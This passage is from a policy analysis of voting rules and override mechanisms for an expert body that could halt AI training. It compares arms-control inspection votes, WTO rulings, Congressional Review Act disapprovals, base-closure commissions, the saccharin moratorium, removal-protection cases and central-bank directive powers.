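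Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, states that want an on-site inspection would need 30 votes from the 51-member Executive Council within 96 hours. Any 22 members could block the inspection by not voting. In the text published by the CTBTO, the organization preparing for the treaty to take effect, three of the six regional groups together have exactly 22 seats: Eastern Europe; the Middle East and South Asia; and South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East. The two states in the dispute may speak but not vote, so if both had seats, 20 other members could block the inspection.

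| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Votes required | 31 to stop it | 30 to approve it |
| Fewest members that can stop it | 31 | 22 |
| Fewest members that can ensure it goes ahead | 11 | 30 |

Twelve hours is barely enough for diplomats to get instructions from their capitals, so a deadline that short hurts whichever side needs the votes. Under the chemical weapons rule, it hurts the side trying to stop the inspection. Under the test ban treaty, the same deadline would hurt the accuser. That treaty allows 96 hours, which also gives the accused state time to explain itself, as it must within 72 hours of being asked.

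The test ban treaty requires a vote to approve an inspection, but once inspectors are in the country, the inspection continues unless states vote to end it. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and a majority of all members, 26 states, then has 72 hours to vote to stop the inspection. Drilling for evidence needs a separate majority in favor. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, their recommendation stands unless two-thirds of the members, 34 states, reject it. An AI treaty could use a similar rule for lifting a halt, so that training resumes when the experts clear it unless a large majority objects.

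In negotiations over the default for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the United States wanted inspections to be hard to stop, and China wanted them to require approval. In August 1996, negotiators satisfied China by raising the threshold for approving an inspection from a simple majority to 30 votes. No state has been able to use the procedure, because the treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that haven't.

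Even the Chemical Weapons Convention applies its reverse vote only to the inspection. After the inspectors report, the Council decides whether the state broke the treaty and what to do about it. These decisions normally require two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so fourteen states can block action on a report, although it would have taken 31 to stop the inspection that produced it. Governments seem much more willing to let inspections proceed by default than penalties. For AI, this supports a reverse vote on testing a saved copy of a model more clearly than a reverse vote on halting its training.

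### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

The rule strongly favors the accuser. However, the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, and none appears to have done so since, as of the end of November 2026.

States have had suspected violations that could have prompted a challenge inspection. In April 2018, for example, a gas-cylinder bomb dropped from a Syrian government helicopter killed about 43 people in Douma, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). The voting rule can't be directly to blame for the lack of inspections, since no request has ever reached a vote.

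*Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, offers two explanations. The first is that the accused state might refuse entry. The Convention obliges it to admit the inspectors, but they can't force their way in. FDD suggests that members have similarly avoided authorizing a mission to Russia because a refusal would publicly show the OPCW to be powerless. But a refusal would also breach the treaty, which could help an accuser whose main aim was to build a case.

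The second explanation is retaliation. States may hesitate to request inspections because any requests made against them in return would be hard to block. If the United States demanded an inspection in Iran, Iran could demand one at an American military laboratory, and the United States would need 31 votes within 12 hours to stop it. The Convention forbids abusive requests, and the Council may consider charging the requesting state for the cost of one, but a government that wanted to embarrass a rival might be willing to pay.

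Members also have less confrontational options. The OPCW reports that they have asked for ad hoc operations instead, and lists missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and Britain. These work well when the victim of an attack invites the inspectors, but are much less useful when the suspect controls the site.

Sudan provides a recent test of these explanations. In 2025, the United States determined that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and imposed sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*, Sudan denied this and complained that the United States had not gone through the OPCW, on whose Council Sudan sat. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Sudan said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW in checking the allegations.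 If Sudan meant it, that should have made a refusal less likely.

According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026), former OPCW officials reported in September that there was credible evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals, but too little to conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) noted that any member could request a challenge inspection. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) reported that by late November some members had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX. When a member makes such a request through the Council, the accused state has ten days to reply in writing, and no inspectors visit.

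Fear of refusal or retaliation may not be the main reason the United States did not request an inspection in this case. It could impose sanctions without sharing its evidence or waiting for anyone else. To request an inspection, it would have had to give the information behind its suspicion, which might have exposed intelligence sources. Inspectors who arrived long after a chlorine attack might also have found nothing, and Sudan would have presented that as proof of innocence.

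States would probably be just as reluctant under an AI treaty that let only governments start the procedure. The United States and China each have data centers they wouldn't want the other's inspectors to enter, and much of what either knows about the other's training runs would come from spying. A reverse vote is more useful when the expert body can act on its own, as the technical body in the MIRI draft can when it pauses a run. A treaty could also require the expert body to issue a finding on every large run at fixed points in training, so that no official would have to choose to accuse anyone.

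### Trade rulings that stand unless everyone rejects them

Governments have used a reverse vote far more often at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where members have brought more than six hundred disputes since 1995. Exporters who lose sales to an illegal tariff press their governments to complain, and a government that wins its complaint gains a specific benefit, while one that requests a chemical weapons inspection gains nothing comparable.

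When a WTO member complains that another has broken the trade rules, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case and writes a report. The report binds the parties only after the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every member, adopts it. If neither party appeals, the body must adopt the report within sixty days of its circulation to members, unless it decides by consensus not to. A consensus means that no member present objects, so the winning party can prevent a rejection by objecting to it. Members have never rejected a report this way.

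The rule before 1995 was the reverse. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, a report needed consensus to be adopted, so the losing government could block it. Losing governments still let most reports through, partly because they expected to win other cases and wanted those rulings adopted. The veto mattered most when the economic or political stakes were high.

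A trade dispute over bananas shows the effect of changing the default. The European Community gave preferential access to bananas from former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Latin American exporters won two GATT cases against its import rules, in 1993 and 1994, but the Community blocked adoption of both reports. Several Latin American countries and the United States then brought a new case under the WTO, and in September 1997 members adopted the rulings against the Community over its opposition.

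Although a reverse vote can prevent the losing party from cancelling a ruling, it can't force that party to comply. After the ruling was adopted, the Community changed its rules, but not enough to satisfy the complainants. In 1999 the WTO authorized the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $191 million of European trade a year, and the parties did not reach a settlement until 2009.

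### How the United States disabled the appeal stage

The founders of the WTO gave losing parties an appeal in place of the veto. The Appellate Body had seven members serving four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. WTO governments also adopted its reports unless they agreed by consensus to reject them. But appointments to the body still required consensus, so any government could block one.

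The United States had complained for years that the Appellate Body went beyond its mandate, created obligations governments had never agreed to, treated its earlier reports as precedent and missed its ninety-day deadline. American officials particularly disliked its rulings against a method the United States used to calculate duties on unfairly cheap imports. In 2016, the Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean member because of how he had decided cases. The Trump administration blocked all new appointments from 2017, and the Biden administration continued the block.

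By 11 December 2019, only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal, and that member's term ended in November 2020. Under the rules, governments can't adopt a panel's report until any appeal is finished. A government that loses can therefore keep the ruling without legal force indefinitely by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. This in effect restored the loser's veto, although nobody had amended the rule on adoption. The United States filed such an appeal in October 2020, after a panel ruled against its tariffs on Chinese goods, and Indonesia did the same in 2022, after losing to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore.

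The reverse vote may have been too strong. Members could correct a legal interpretation they disliked only by adopting a new one with a three-quarters vote or by amending the agreements, and both were close to impossible in practice. This gave a government that objected to a ruling more reason to attack the Appellate Body itself. If the United States had been able to set aside an occasional decision by giving something up in return, it might have left the Appellate Body alone.

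The other interpretation is that the founders made a drafting mistake when they prevented a single objector from blocking rulings but let one block the appointment of judges. The rules could have kept judges in office until they were replaced, or allowed a vote when consensus failed. This mistake seems to explain how the system failed, but it doesn't show that a better-drafted system would have survived, since a large country with a serious grievance can also ignore rulings, stop paying or leave. The United States had a lasting grievance. By early 2025, it had rejected a proposal to start filling the seats on more than eighty occasions, although 130 members supported it.

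In 2020, the European Union, China and other members partly repaired the damage by setting up an arbitration arrangement that hears appeals between its participants. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement doesn't bind it.

An expert body can also lose capacity without any vote if members don't pay for it. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, and might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. The report doesn't suggest that the United States withheld the money to influence a finding, but a government that wanted to could use the same method. An AI treaty with a reverse vote would need to protect its experts' appointments and funding, for example through terms that continue until a successor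 takes over and several years' money paid in advance.

### The same rules in an AI council

Suppose the founders of an AI council had to choose between the two inspection rules. Under the first, a halt would need approval from about 59 percent of members, the same share as in the test ban treaty (30 of 51). Under the second, a halt would stand unless three-quarters of all members rejected it, as with chemical weapons inspections. If a decision needs *q* votes in a council of *n* members, then *n* − *q* + 1 members can prevent it.

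| Council members | Votes to approve a halt | Members that can block approval | Votes to cancel a halt | Members that can keep it in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| 40 | 24 | 17 | 30 | 11 |

If the council had fifteen members and the experts wanted to halt an American company's training run, the United States would need six other members to block approval. Under the reverse vote, it would need eleven others to cancel the halt. In a council of forty, those numbers would be sixteen and twenty-nine.

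Abstentions would make the difference larger in practice, because cautious governments often avoid taking sides. The IAEA Board adopted its June 2025 finding against Iran with 19 of 35 members in favor, three against and 11 abstaining. The finding would have failed under the first rule, which would have required 21 votes in favor, but stood under the second, which would have required 27 votes to reject it.

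In a council of two, as in the MIRI draft, any threshold above half requires both votes, so only the default matters. If a halt needs approval, the United States and China can each protect their own companies by withholding their vote. Under a reverse vote, a halt stands unless both reject it, so each can keep the other's training run stopped. That probably makes the draft's single-member veto easier for the two governments to accept.

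Both weapons treaties also bar the accused state from voting. In a council of fifteen, that rule would reduce the number of other members needed to keep a halt in force from four to three, and the number needed to block approval from seven to six. In a council of two, only one member could vote on a decision that needs two votes, so no halt could be approved under the first rule or cancelled under the second. Lowering the threshold to one vote would let the rival decide alone. A reverse vote that excludes the accused therefore needs a council with enough other members to judge a dispute between the United States and China, and both countries would have to agree to let those members judge it.

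## How legislatures override independent agencies

Congress has tried several ways of approving or cancelling the decisions of American regulatory agencies, which make rules under powers Congress has given them. Unlike a treaty council, Congress is constrained by the US Constitution, which gives the president a part in almost every override. A law on AI halts therefore cannot give Congress the last word just by setting a voting threshold.

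### Why Congress cannot cancel a halt by itself

Until 1983, Congress often controlled agencies with a *legislative veto*, a clause that let one or both chambers cancel an agency's decision without the president's signature. According to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*, Congress hoped to use the veto to recover some of the power that had moved to the agencies. Justice Powell (1983), concurring in *INS v. Chadha*, noted that Congress had put such clauses into "literally hundreds" of statutes since the 1930s.

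The case that ended the practice concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya who had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge let him stay because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. In December 1975, the House of Representatives cancelled that decision and similar ones for five other people, without debate or a recorded vote and without needing approval from the Senate or the president.

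In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the clause by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the House's veto was legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights, and that legislation must pass both chambers and then go to the president. Justice White dissented, arguing that modern government needs more flexibility. Two weeks later, the Court applied the ruling to vetoes by both chambers together. Congress had used one to block a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that would have made used-car dealers disclose known defects.

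Congress needs a joint resolution to cancel an AI halt. A simple resolution of one chamber or a concurrent resolution of both is not enough. A joint resolution becomes law only if the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. If every member votes, a president who supports the halt can keep it in force with the votes of 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators.

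A 1976 law let Congress end a national emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. After *Chadha*, Congress had to replace this with a procedure subject to veto. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the required two-thirds, and the emergency continued.

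An unconstitutional override clause could also leave experts with more power than legislators intended. Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha* quotes the passage in which the justices held that they could remove the veto clause and leave the rest of the statute in force. If a law let an expert panel halt AI training but allowed either chamber to cancel the halt, a court could likewise strike out the cancellation clause and leave the panel to decide alone.

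Congress can still give each chamber the power to end a halt. If the law makes a halt lapse after sixty days unless a joint resolution confirms it, either chamber can end the halt by not voting on the resolution. This is consistent with *Chadha* because the halt would expire under the terms of the original law.

### The Congressional Review Act

In 1996, Congress passed the Congressional Review Act, a lawful substitute for the legislative veto. Its sponsors, whom Cramer (2026) quotes in an article defending the act, wanted the public to be able to take concerns about new rules to "politically accountable, elected officials".

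An agency sends each finished rule to both chambers of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. A major rule, roughly one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year, normally can't take effect for sixty days after that. Members have sixty days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. If a rule arrives too late in a session, they get a new period in the next session.

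The Senate then considers the resolution under fast-track rules. Thirty senators can bring it out of committee after twenty days, nobody can amend or filibuster it, and debate lasts at most ten hours. A simple majority is therefore enough, whereas most bills need sixty votes. The House uses its ordinary procedures. If both chambers pass the resolution, it goes to the president.

Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency's rule stands if Congress does nothing. If a resolution disapproving the rule becomes law, the rule has no effect, and the agency may not issue another "in substantially the same form" unless a later law allows it. The Act also prevents courts from reviewing what Congress does under it, as Hart-Curran (2026) explains in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*.

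| Period | Rules overturned | Who controlled the government |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0 | Democratic president, Republican Congress |
| 2001 | 1 | Republicans, after a Democratic president |
| 2002–2016 | 0 | Various |
| 2017–2020 | 16 | Republicans until 2019, after a Democratic president |
| 2021–2024 | 3 | Democrats until 2023, after a Republican president |
| 2025 | 22 | Republicans, after a Democratic president |
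| 2026 | At least 1 | Republicans |

The counts up to 2025 come from Brugger's *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (2026), and Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) gives the same total of 42. These numbers are very small compared with the more than 109,000 rules that agencies issued between 1996 and March 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*. Congress had overturned only twenty rules by the time Joe Biden left office in January 2025.

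Nearly all the overrides came after a new president took over from the other party and, with a Congress controlled by the president's own party, cancelled rules that the previous administration had issued. The Democrats had the same opportunity in 2009 but overturned nothing. Without a change of party, a president has little reason to sign a disapproval of a rule issued by their own appointees. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* reports that presidents had vetoed 17 disapprovals by the end of 2025, and all 17 rules survived.

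One of the exceptions concerned an agency the president did not yet control. In July 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, still led by an Obama appointee, issued a rule that made it easier for customers to join class actions against banks. The Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel it, with the vice president breaking the tie, and President Trump signed the resolution. An independent AI panel with members appointed under a previous administration would be in much the same position.

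Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control on 3 January, as Mesa (2026) reports in *Democrats are helping push through GOP agenda despite historic blue wave*. They can pass disapprovals of the Trump administration's rules, but in both chambers they will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If a federal agency halted AI training in 2027 with Trump's support, Congress probably could not overturn the halt.

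### Old decisions and decisions that are not rules

The sixty-day limit has proved weaker than it looked because it starts only when Congress receives a rule, and agencies don't usually submit guidance documents, land orders and similar decisions. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that the period for disapproving such a decision can't expire because it never began. Members can ask GAO whether an old decision counts as a rule, and if GAO says it does, the period begins years later. The Trump administration has also submitted Biden-era decisions so that Congress could overturn them.

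In 2023, the Interior Department closed about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota to new mining for twenty years. It did not submit the order to Congress. In April 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 49 to cancel the order (Bloomberg Government, *Mining Ban Near Minnesota Wilderness Area Repealed by Senate*, 2026), and Trump signed the resolution on 27 April (White House, *Congressional Bill H.J.Res. 140 Signed into Law*, 2026).

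In 2025, Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel California's permission to set its own vehicle emissions standards, even though the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both advised that the permission was not a rule. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, The Regulatory Review, 2026) argues that this expanded use of the Act is illegal and threatens countless long-settled decisions. Supporters reply that it makes agencies answer to elected officials for more of their actions. California has sued, but Brugger thinks the courts are unlikely to restore the permission.

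A federal limit on the computing power used in training would be a rule under the Act. An order to stop one company's run probably would not, because the Act excludes rules that apply only to particular parties. But after the California vote, an agency couldn't count on that exclusion. It could protect itself by sending every halt to Congress immediately, following the GW center's general advice to agencies. Once the period for a simple-majority vote has started, its deadline still matters. In June 2026, an attempt to overturn the management plan for a national monument in Utah all but failed when that period expired, according to the National Parks Conservation Association's *Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument Management Plan Survives Congressional Threat* (2026).

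The ban on reissuing a similar rule would do more damage in AI than in most fields. If Congress cancelled a compute limit in March and evaluators found strong new evidence of danger in September, the agency couldn't restore the limit without a new law. It is unclear exactly how different a replacement has to be. In 2017, Congress cancelled a rule that made oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments, although an older statute still required the Securities and Exchange Commission to issue one. The commission did not adopt a different version until December 2020. An AI law could avoid this problem by letting the expert body issue a new finding whenever it has new evidence.

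### Requiring approval for every major rule

Many Republicans want Congress to approve major rules before they take effect. Their bill, the REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny), would block a major rule unless, within seventy of Congress's working days, both chambers passed a joint resolution of approval and the president signed it. The House passed versions of the bill five times between 2011 and 2023, but the Senate passed none of them.

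The REINS Act would require Congress to ratify major rules before they take effect, rather than override them afterward. The House can't cancel a rule under the Congressional Review Act without the Senate and usually the president, but under REINS it could block any major rule by not scheduling a vote on it. That would restore most of the power that a single chamber lost in *Chadha* while meeting the Court's requirements for legislation.

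Supporters think elected representatives should vote on rules that cost the public so much. This argument is reasonable for a permanent rule on something like factory emissions, where little would change while Congress debated for months. It is weaker for a compute limit, because developers could complete large training runs before the seventy days were over. Agencies also issue dozens of major rules a year, and many of them would fail because Congress ran out of time, whatever members thought of them.

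The bill contains an exception that suits AI better. The president could put a major rule into effect for ninety days by declaring it necessary because of an imminent threat to health or safety, or for national security. This would work as a provisional halt. But the president, not the agency's experts, would decide whether to use the exception, and could use it only once per rule.

### Closing military bases as a single package

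Congress has been most willing to accept unpopular expert recommendations when it could vote only on all of them at once. By the late 1980s, the Defense Department had many bases it no longer needed, but members of Congress were protecting the ones in their own districts. A 1977 law had also made major bases very hard to close. After several attempts to break the deadlock failed, Congress created an independent commission in 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*. The Secretary of Defense appointed its members, which led to complaints of partisanship, so from 1991 the president appointed them with the Senate's consent.

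In each of the later rounds, the Defense Department proposed a list of closures, and the commission reviewed it, held hearings and made changes. The president could accept the commission's list or return it with objections, but could not remove individual bases. The commission could revise a returned list once, and the round ended if the president still didn't approve it.

A list of base closures approved by the president took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days, or before the session ended if that came sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) explains that the 45 days exclude recesses longer than three days. The law prescribed the wording of the resolution to reject the list and banned amendments. The resolution also needed the president's signature or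 a two-thirds majority, and a president who had just approved the list would probably veto it.

There were five rounds, and in each one a single chamber voted on rejection.

| Round | Vote | For rejecting the list | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | House, 18 April 1989 | 43 | 381 |
| 1991 | House, 30 July 1991 | 60 | 364 |
| 1993 | Senate, 20 September 1993 | 12 | 83 |
| 1995 | House, 8 September 1995 | 75 | 343 |
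| 2005 | House, 27 October 2005 | 85 | 324 |

In the first four rounds, the commissions recommended closing 97 major bases. By 2001, the government had finished all the work and saved a net total of about $16.7 billion, according to *Military Base Closures: Agreement on a 2005 Round*.

If members of Congress had voted on one base at a time, a representative from Maine could have promised to vote to save a base in Texas in exchange for help with one in Maine, and enough deals like this could have saved most of the bases on the list. With a single package, members could save a local base only by rejecting every closure. Most had no local base on the list and no reason to reject it. Members who did have one could vote against the package and tell their voters that they had tried to save the base.

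The president could soften a list somewhat after approving it. In 1995, Bill Clinton accepted the closure of two large air force maintenance centers in California and Texas but announced that private contractors would take over much of the work on site, which would save jobs in two important states before an election. Republicans accused Clinton of politicizing the process, and Congress refused for several years to authorize another round. It has authorized none since the 2005 round, although the Defense Department has asked for one. The 2005 round went well over budget, which probably made Congress more reluctant.

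A package is harder to put together for AI. If a panel finds one model dangerous, Congress votes on one company's case, and that company can direct all its lobbying at that vote. A general compute limit would be closer to a base closure list if Congress could only accept or reject it as a whole. The panel could also review all large training runs together at fixed intervals and send Congress one list of those it wanted stopped. But it would need the power to stop a run between reviews, because some models would reach the trigger before the next list was due.

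The base closure votes also show that Congress cannot reliably bind itself to vote. The statute let any member force a vote on rejecting the closures, but the Constitution allows each chamber to set its own rules, even when a statute provides otherwise. In 2005, the House decided that only the majority leader or someone the leader chose could call up the resolution. The House still voted that year, but its leaders could have let the closures take effect without a vote. A legal duty to hold a recorded vote on every AI finding would have the same weakness, so the law would need a default outcome that legislators could accept if no vote took place.

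### A board that never had any members

In 2010, Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board as part of President Obama's health care law to limit spending on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Whenever Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per patient would grow faster than a target, the fifteen-member board had to propose savings. Its proposals would have been even harder to reject than a list of base closures. The Secretary of Health and Human Services would carry out the board's proposals unless Congress passed its own plan with equal savings, and waiving that condition required a three-fifths vote in the Senate.

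The board never met. Obama nominated no members, and Medicare spending grew too slowly for the actuary to trigger a proposal. Opponents attacked it as a group of unelected officials who would ration care, although the law forbade rationing. In November 2017, the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish it, with many Democrats in favor, and the repeal became law in February 2018 as part of a budget deal.

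The base closure commissions had several advantages over the Medicare board. Each commission had one job and then dissolved, and its list harmed a limited number of districts. The board was permanent, and every district has older patients, doctors and hospitals who might lose from lower Medicare spending. The board also had no early results to help it win support. A standing AI panel would have some of the same problems, especially if it could halt all large training runs and worry investors across the country.

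The board's founders foresaw that it might have no members. If it failed to make a proposal, the Secretary had to write one. An AI law could similarly name an official to make findings when the panel can't, but that official would probably be closer to the president than the panel would be.

### Saccharin and the evidence that came later

Congress has also overridden a finding that turned out to be misleading about the danger. In March 1977, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Canadian scientists had found bladder tumors in rats whose diet was up to 5 percent saccharin, which for a person would mean drinking hundreds of cans of diet soda a day. The FDA had little choice, because a 1958 law, the Delaney clause, forbade any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, with no exception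 for small doses or low risks.

Diabetics, dieters and the soft drink industry protested, and Congress received an enormous amount of mail. In November 1977, Congress passed a law that prevented the FDA from banning saccharin for eighteen months. The law also required a warning label and commissioned a study from the National Academy of Sciences.

The evidence at that point did not clearly support Congress's position. Another Canadian study had just linked artificial sweeteners to bladder cancer in men. In 1978, the National Academy's committee concluded that saccharin caused cancer in animals and was a potential, though probably weak, cause of cancer in humans. Congress extended the moratorium repeatedly anyway, eventually to 2002.

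Later research supported the decision. A federal study comparing about 3,000 bladder cancer patients with nearly 6,000 other people found no overall increase in risk among saccharin users. Other scientists found that high doses of saccharin form irritating crystals in rat urine, a process that does not seem to occur in people. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991. In 2000, the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress removed the warning label.

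Legislators did not know in 1977 how rat bladders react to saccharin, so Congress should not be credited with better scientific judgment than the FDA. But they had good reason to doubt the legal trigger, because the law treated a correct finding about rats as sufficient proof of an unacceptable danger to people. An AI law that automatically halted training at a certain exam score could have the same kind of flaw, and a political override would be one way to correct it.

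Congress did not intervene when the FDA banned cyclamate, another sweetener, in 1969 after a study of rats. A National Academy committee concluded in 1985 that cyclamate did not seem to cause cancer by itself, but the ban remained. Without an override, a mistaken ban on saccharin might have lasted for decades.

The moratorium let the government collect evidence while people kept using the product. That was a tolerable risk for saccharin, because any cancers would have developed slowly and a ban could have taken effect later. A similar delay would be much harder to justify for a training run in which the model might acquire a dangerous ability within weeks. Legislators also faced almost no accountability for the override. The law did not require them to explain why they thought the FDA was wrong, and if saccharin had caused cancers, most would have appeared long after the vote.

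### Trump v. Slaughter and the dismissal of experts

Congress used to protect some agencies by allowing the president to dismiss their members only for misconduct or neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the FTC in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued to challenge her dismissal.

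The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it. The FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court.

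Roberts also based the decision on accountability. If the president controls the agencies, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." On this view, an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics, because it often depends more on Congress. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice, and she predicted chaos as courts worked out which other officials had lost their protection.

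The Court left a few possible exceptions. On the same day, it ruled in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could remain in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads this as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not given Cook a chance to answer the charges. Under either reading, a new AI agency could hardly use the Federal Reserve's exception, which depends on the Fed's resemblance to national banks of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

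The opinion in *Slaughter* also leaves room for bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. The panel of nine scientists in the hypothetical case might therefore keep its protection from dismissal if it only reported a 30 percent chance that a model had reached the trigger. If it could order the company to stop training, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. American law would then force the choice between authority and autonomy that Brown and Havstad describe for science in general.

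Congress might try to avoid that choice by having a protected panel make findings that an official must carry out. The Supreme Court rejected something similar in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A budget law let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO and can be removed by Congress, decide on spending cuts that the president then had to order. The justices held that this gave executive power to an officer answerable to Congress. A court could reach the same conclusion about an AI panel whose findings left the official no discretion.

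The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit a president's influence, including quorums and supermajority votes. Their effect would depend on whether a halt continues or lapses when the panel cannot act. Suppose at least five of the nine scientists must take part in any decision, including a decision to lift a halt. A president who dismissed five of them would prevent the panel from stopping further training runs, but existing halts would remain in force at least until new members took office. The Senate could delay those appointments by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. If halts instead lapsed unless the panel renewed them, the dismissals would eventually end them all.

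Dismissing the panel's members would be an easier way to override a finding than any vote in Congress. The president would not have to dispute the evidence and could act before the panel had published anything. Congress could then impose the halt itself by law, but it would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

Even a halt that Congress wrote into law would depend on the president to enforce it. A 2024 law banned the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and kept extending that instruction for the rest of the year, and the app stayed available.

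## Overrides that require public reasons or a special committee

Under the Congressional Review Act, the main obstacle to an override is getting enough votes, and members of Congress don't have to explain why they think an agency was wrong. Other laws let a minister or a small committee overrule an expert body, but only publicly, with written reasons or after a hearing. Politicians still make the final decision, but these requirements make each override harder.

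### Government directions to central banks

Many countries let a central bank set interest rates without asking politicians, because a government facing an election may want to cut rates and deal with the inflation later. Australia, Canada and Britain still allow the government to give the bank orders on monetary policy.

| | Australia | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Reserve Bank Act 1959, section 11 | Bank of Canada Act, section 14 | Bank of England Act 1998, section 19 |
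| When the government may act | It and the bank have tried and failed to agree | It has consulted the governor and still disagrees | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it |
| What it must make public | The order, its own statement and the bank's statement | The written directive | The order |
| How long the order lasts | No fixed limit | A period that the directive must state | 28 days unless both houses approve it, and three months at most |
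| Known uses | None | None | None |

The Australian government must formally accept responsibility for the policy and, within fifteen sitting days, put both its own argument and the bank's before Parliament. An AI law could similarly require the government to publish the panel's reply next to the order that cancels a halt. The British order is a provisional override, so the bank gets its power back if Parliament does nothing for 28 days.

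Canada created its power to overrule the central bank after a dispute in 1961. The government wanted looser monetary policy than the bank's governor, James Coyne, but had no lawful way to impose it, so it introduced a bill to declare his job vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill and the Senate rejected it, but Coyne resigned anyway. The next governor, Louis Rasminsky, insisted that the government should be able to overrule the bank openly, and that a governor who couldn't in good conscience carry out the order should resign. Parliament wrote this directive power into law in 1967. A government that can lawfully overrule a decision has less need to remove the person who made it. The WTO's Appellate Body lacked a similar override.

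Australia recently came close to abolishing its government's power to override the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank. In 2023 an independent review recommended repealing the power to make the bank's independence clearer, and the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, introduced a bill to do so. Former treasurers and former governors of the bank objected that an elected government should keep final responsibility for the economy. In September 2024 the Greens, whose votes could carry the bill through the Senate, demanded that Chalmers use the power to cut interest rates, but he refused. The version that Parliament passed in November 2024 kept the power.

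Both supporters and opponents of repeal could cite this as evidence. The power did expose the treasurer to pressure, as supporters would expect. But the treasurer could resist it, probably because an override would have meant signing a public order against the bank's advice and taking responsibility for any inflation that followed.

### Lohmann's model

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) explains why a government might want to make its own override costly. Once workers and firms have agreed on wages expecting low inflation, a government can temporarily raise employment by letting prices rise faster than they expected. Workers and firms anticipate this, so the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff suggested that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Such a banker keeps inflation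 down but does too little about unemployment in a severe recession. In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the banker at a fixed cost, *c*.

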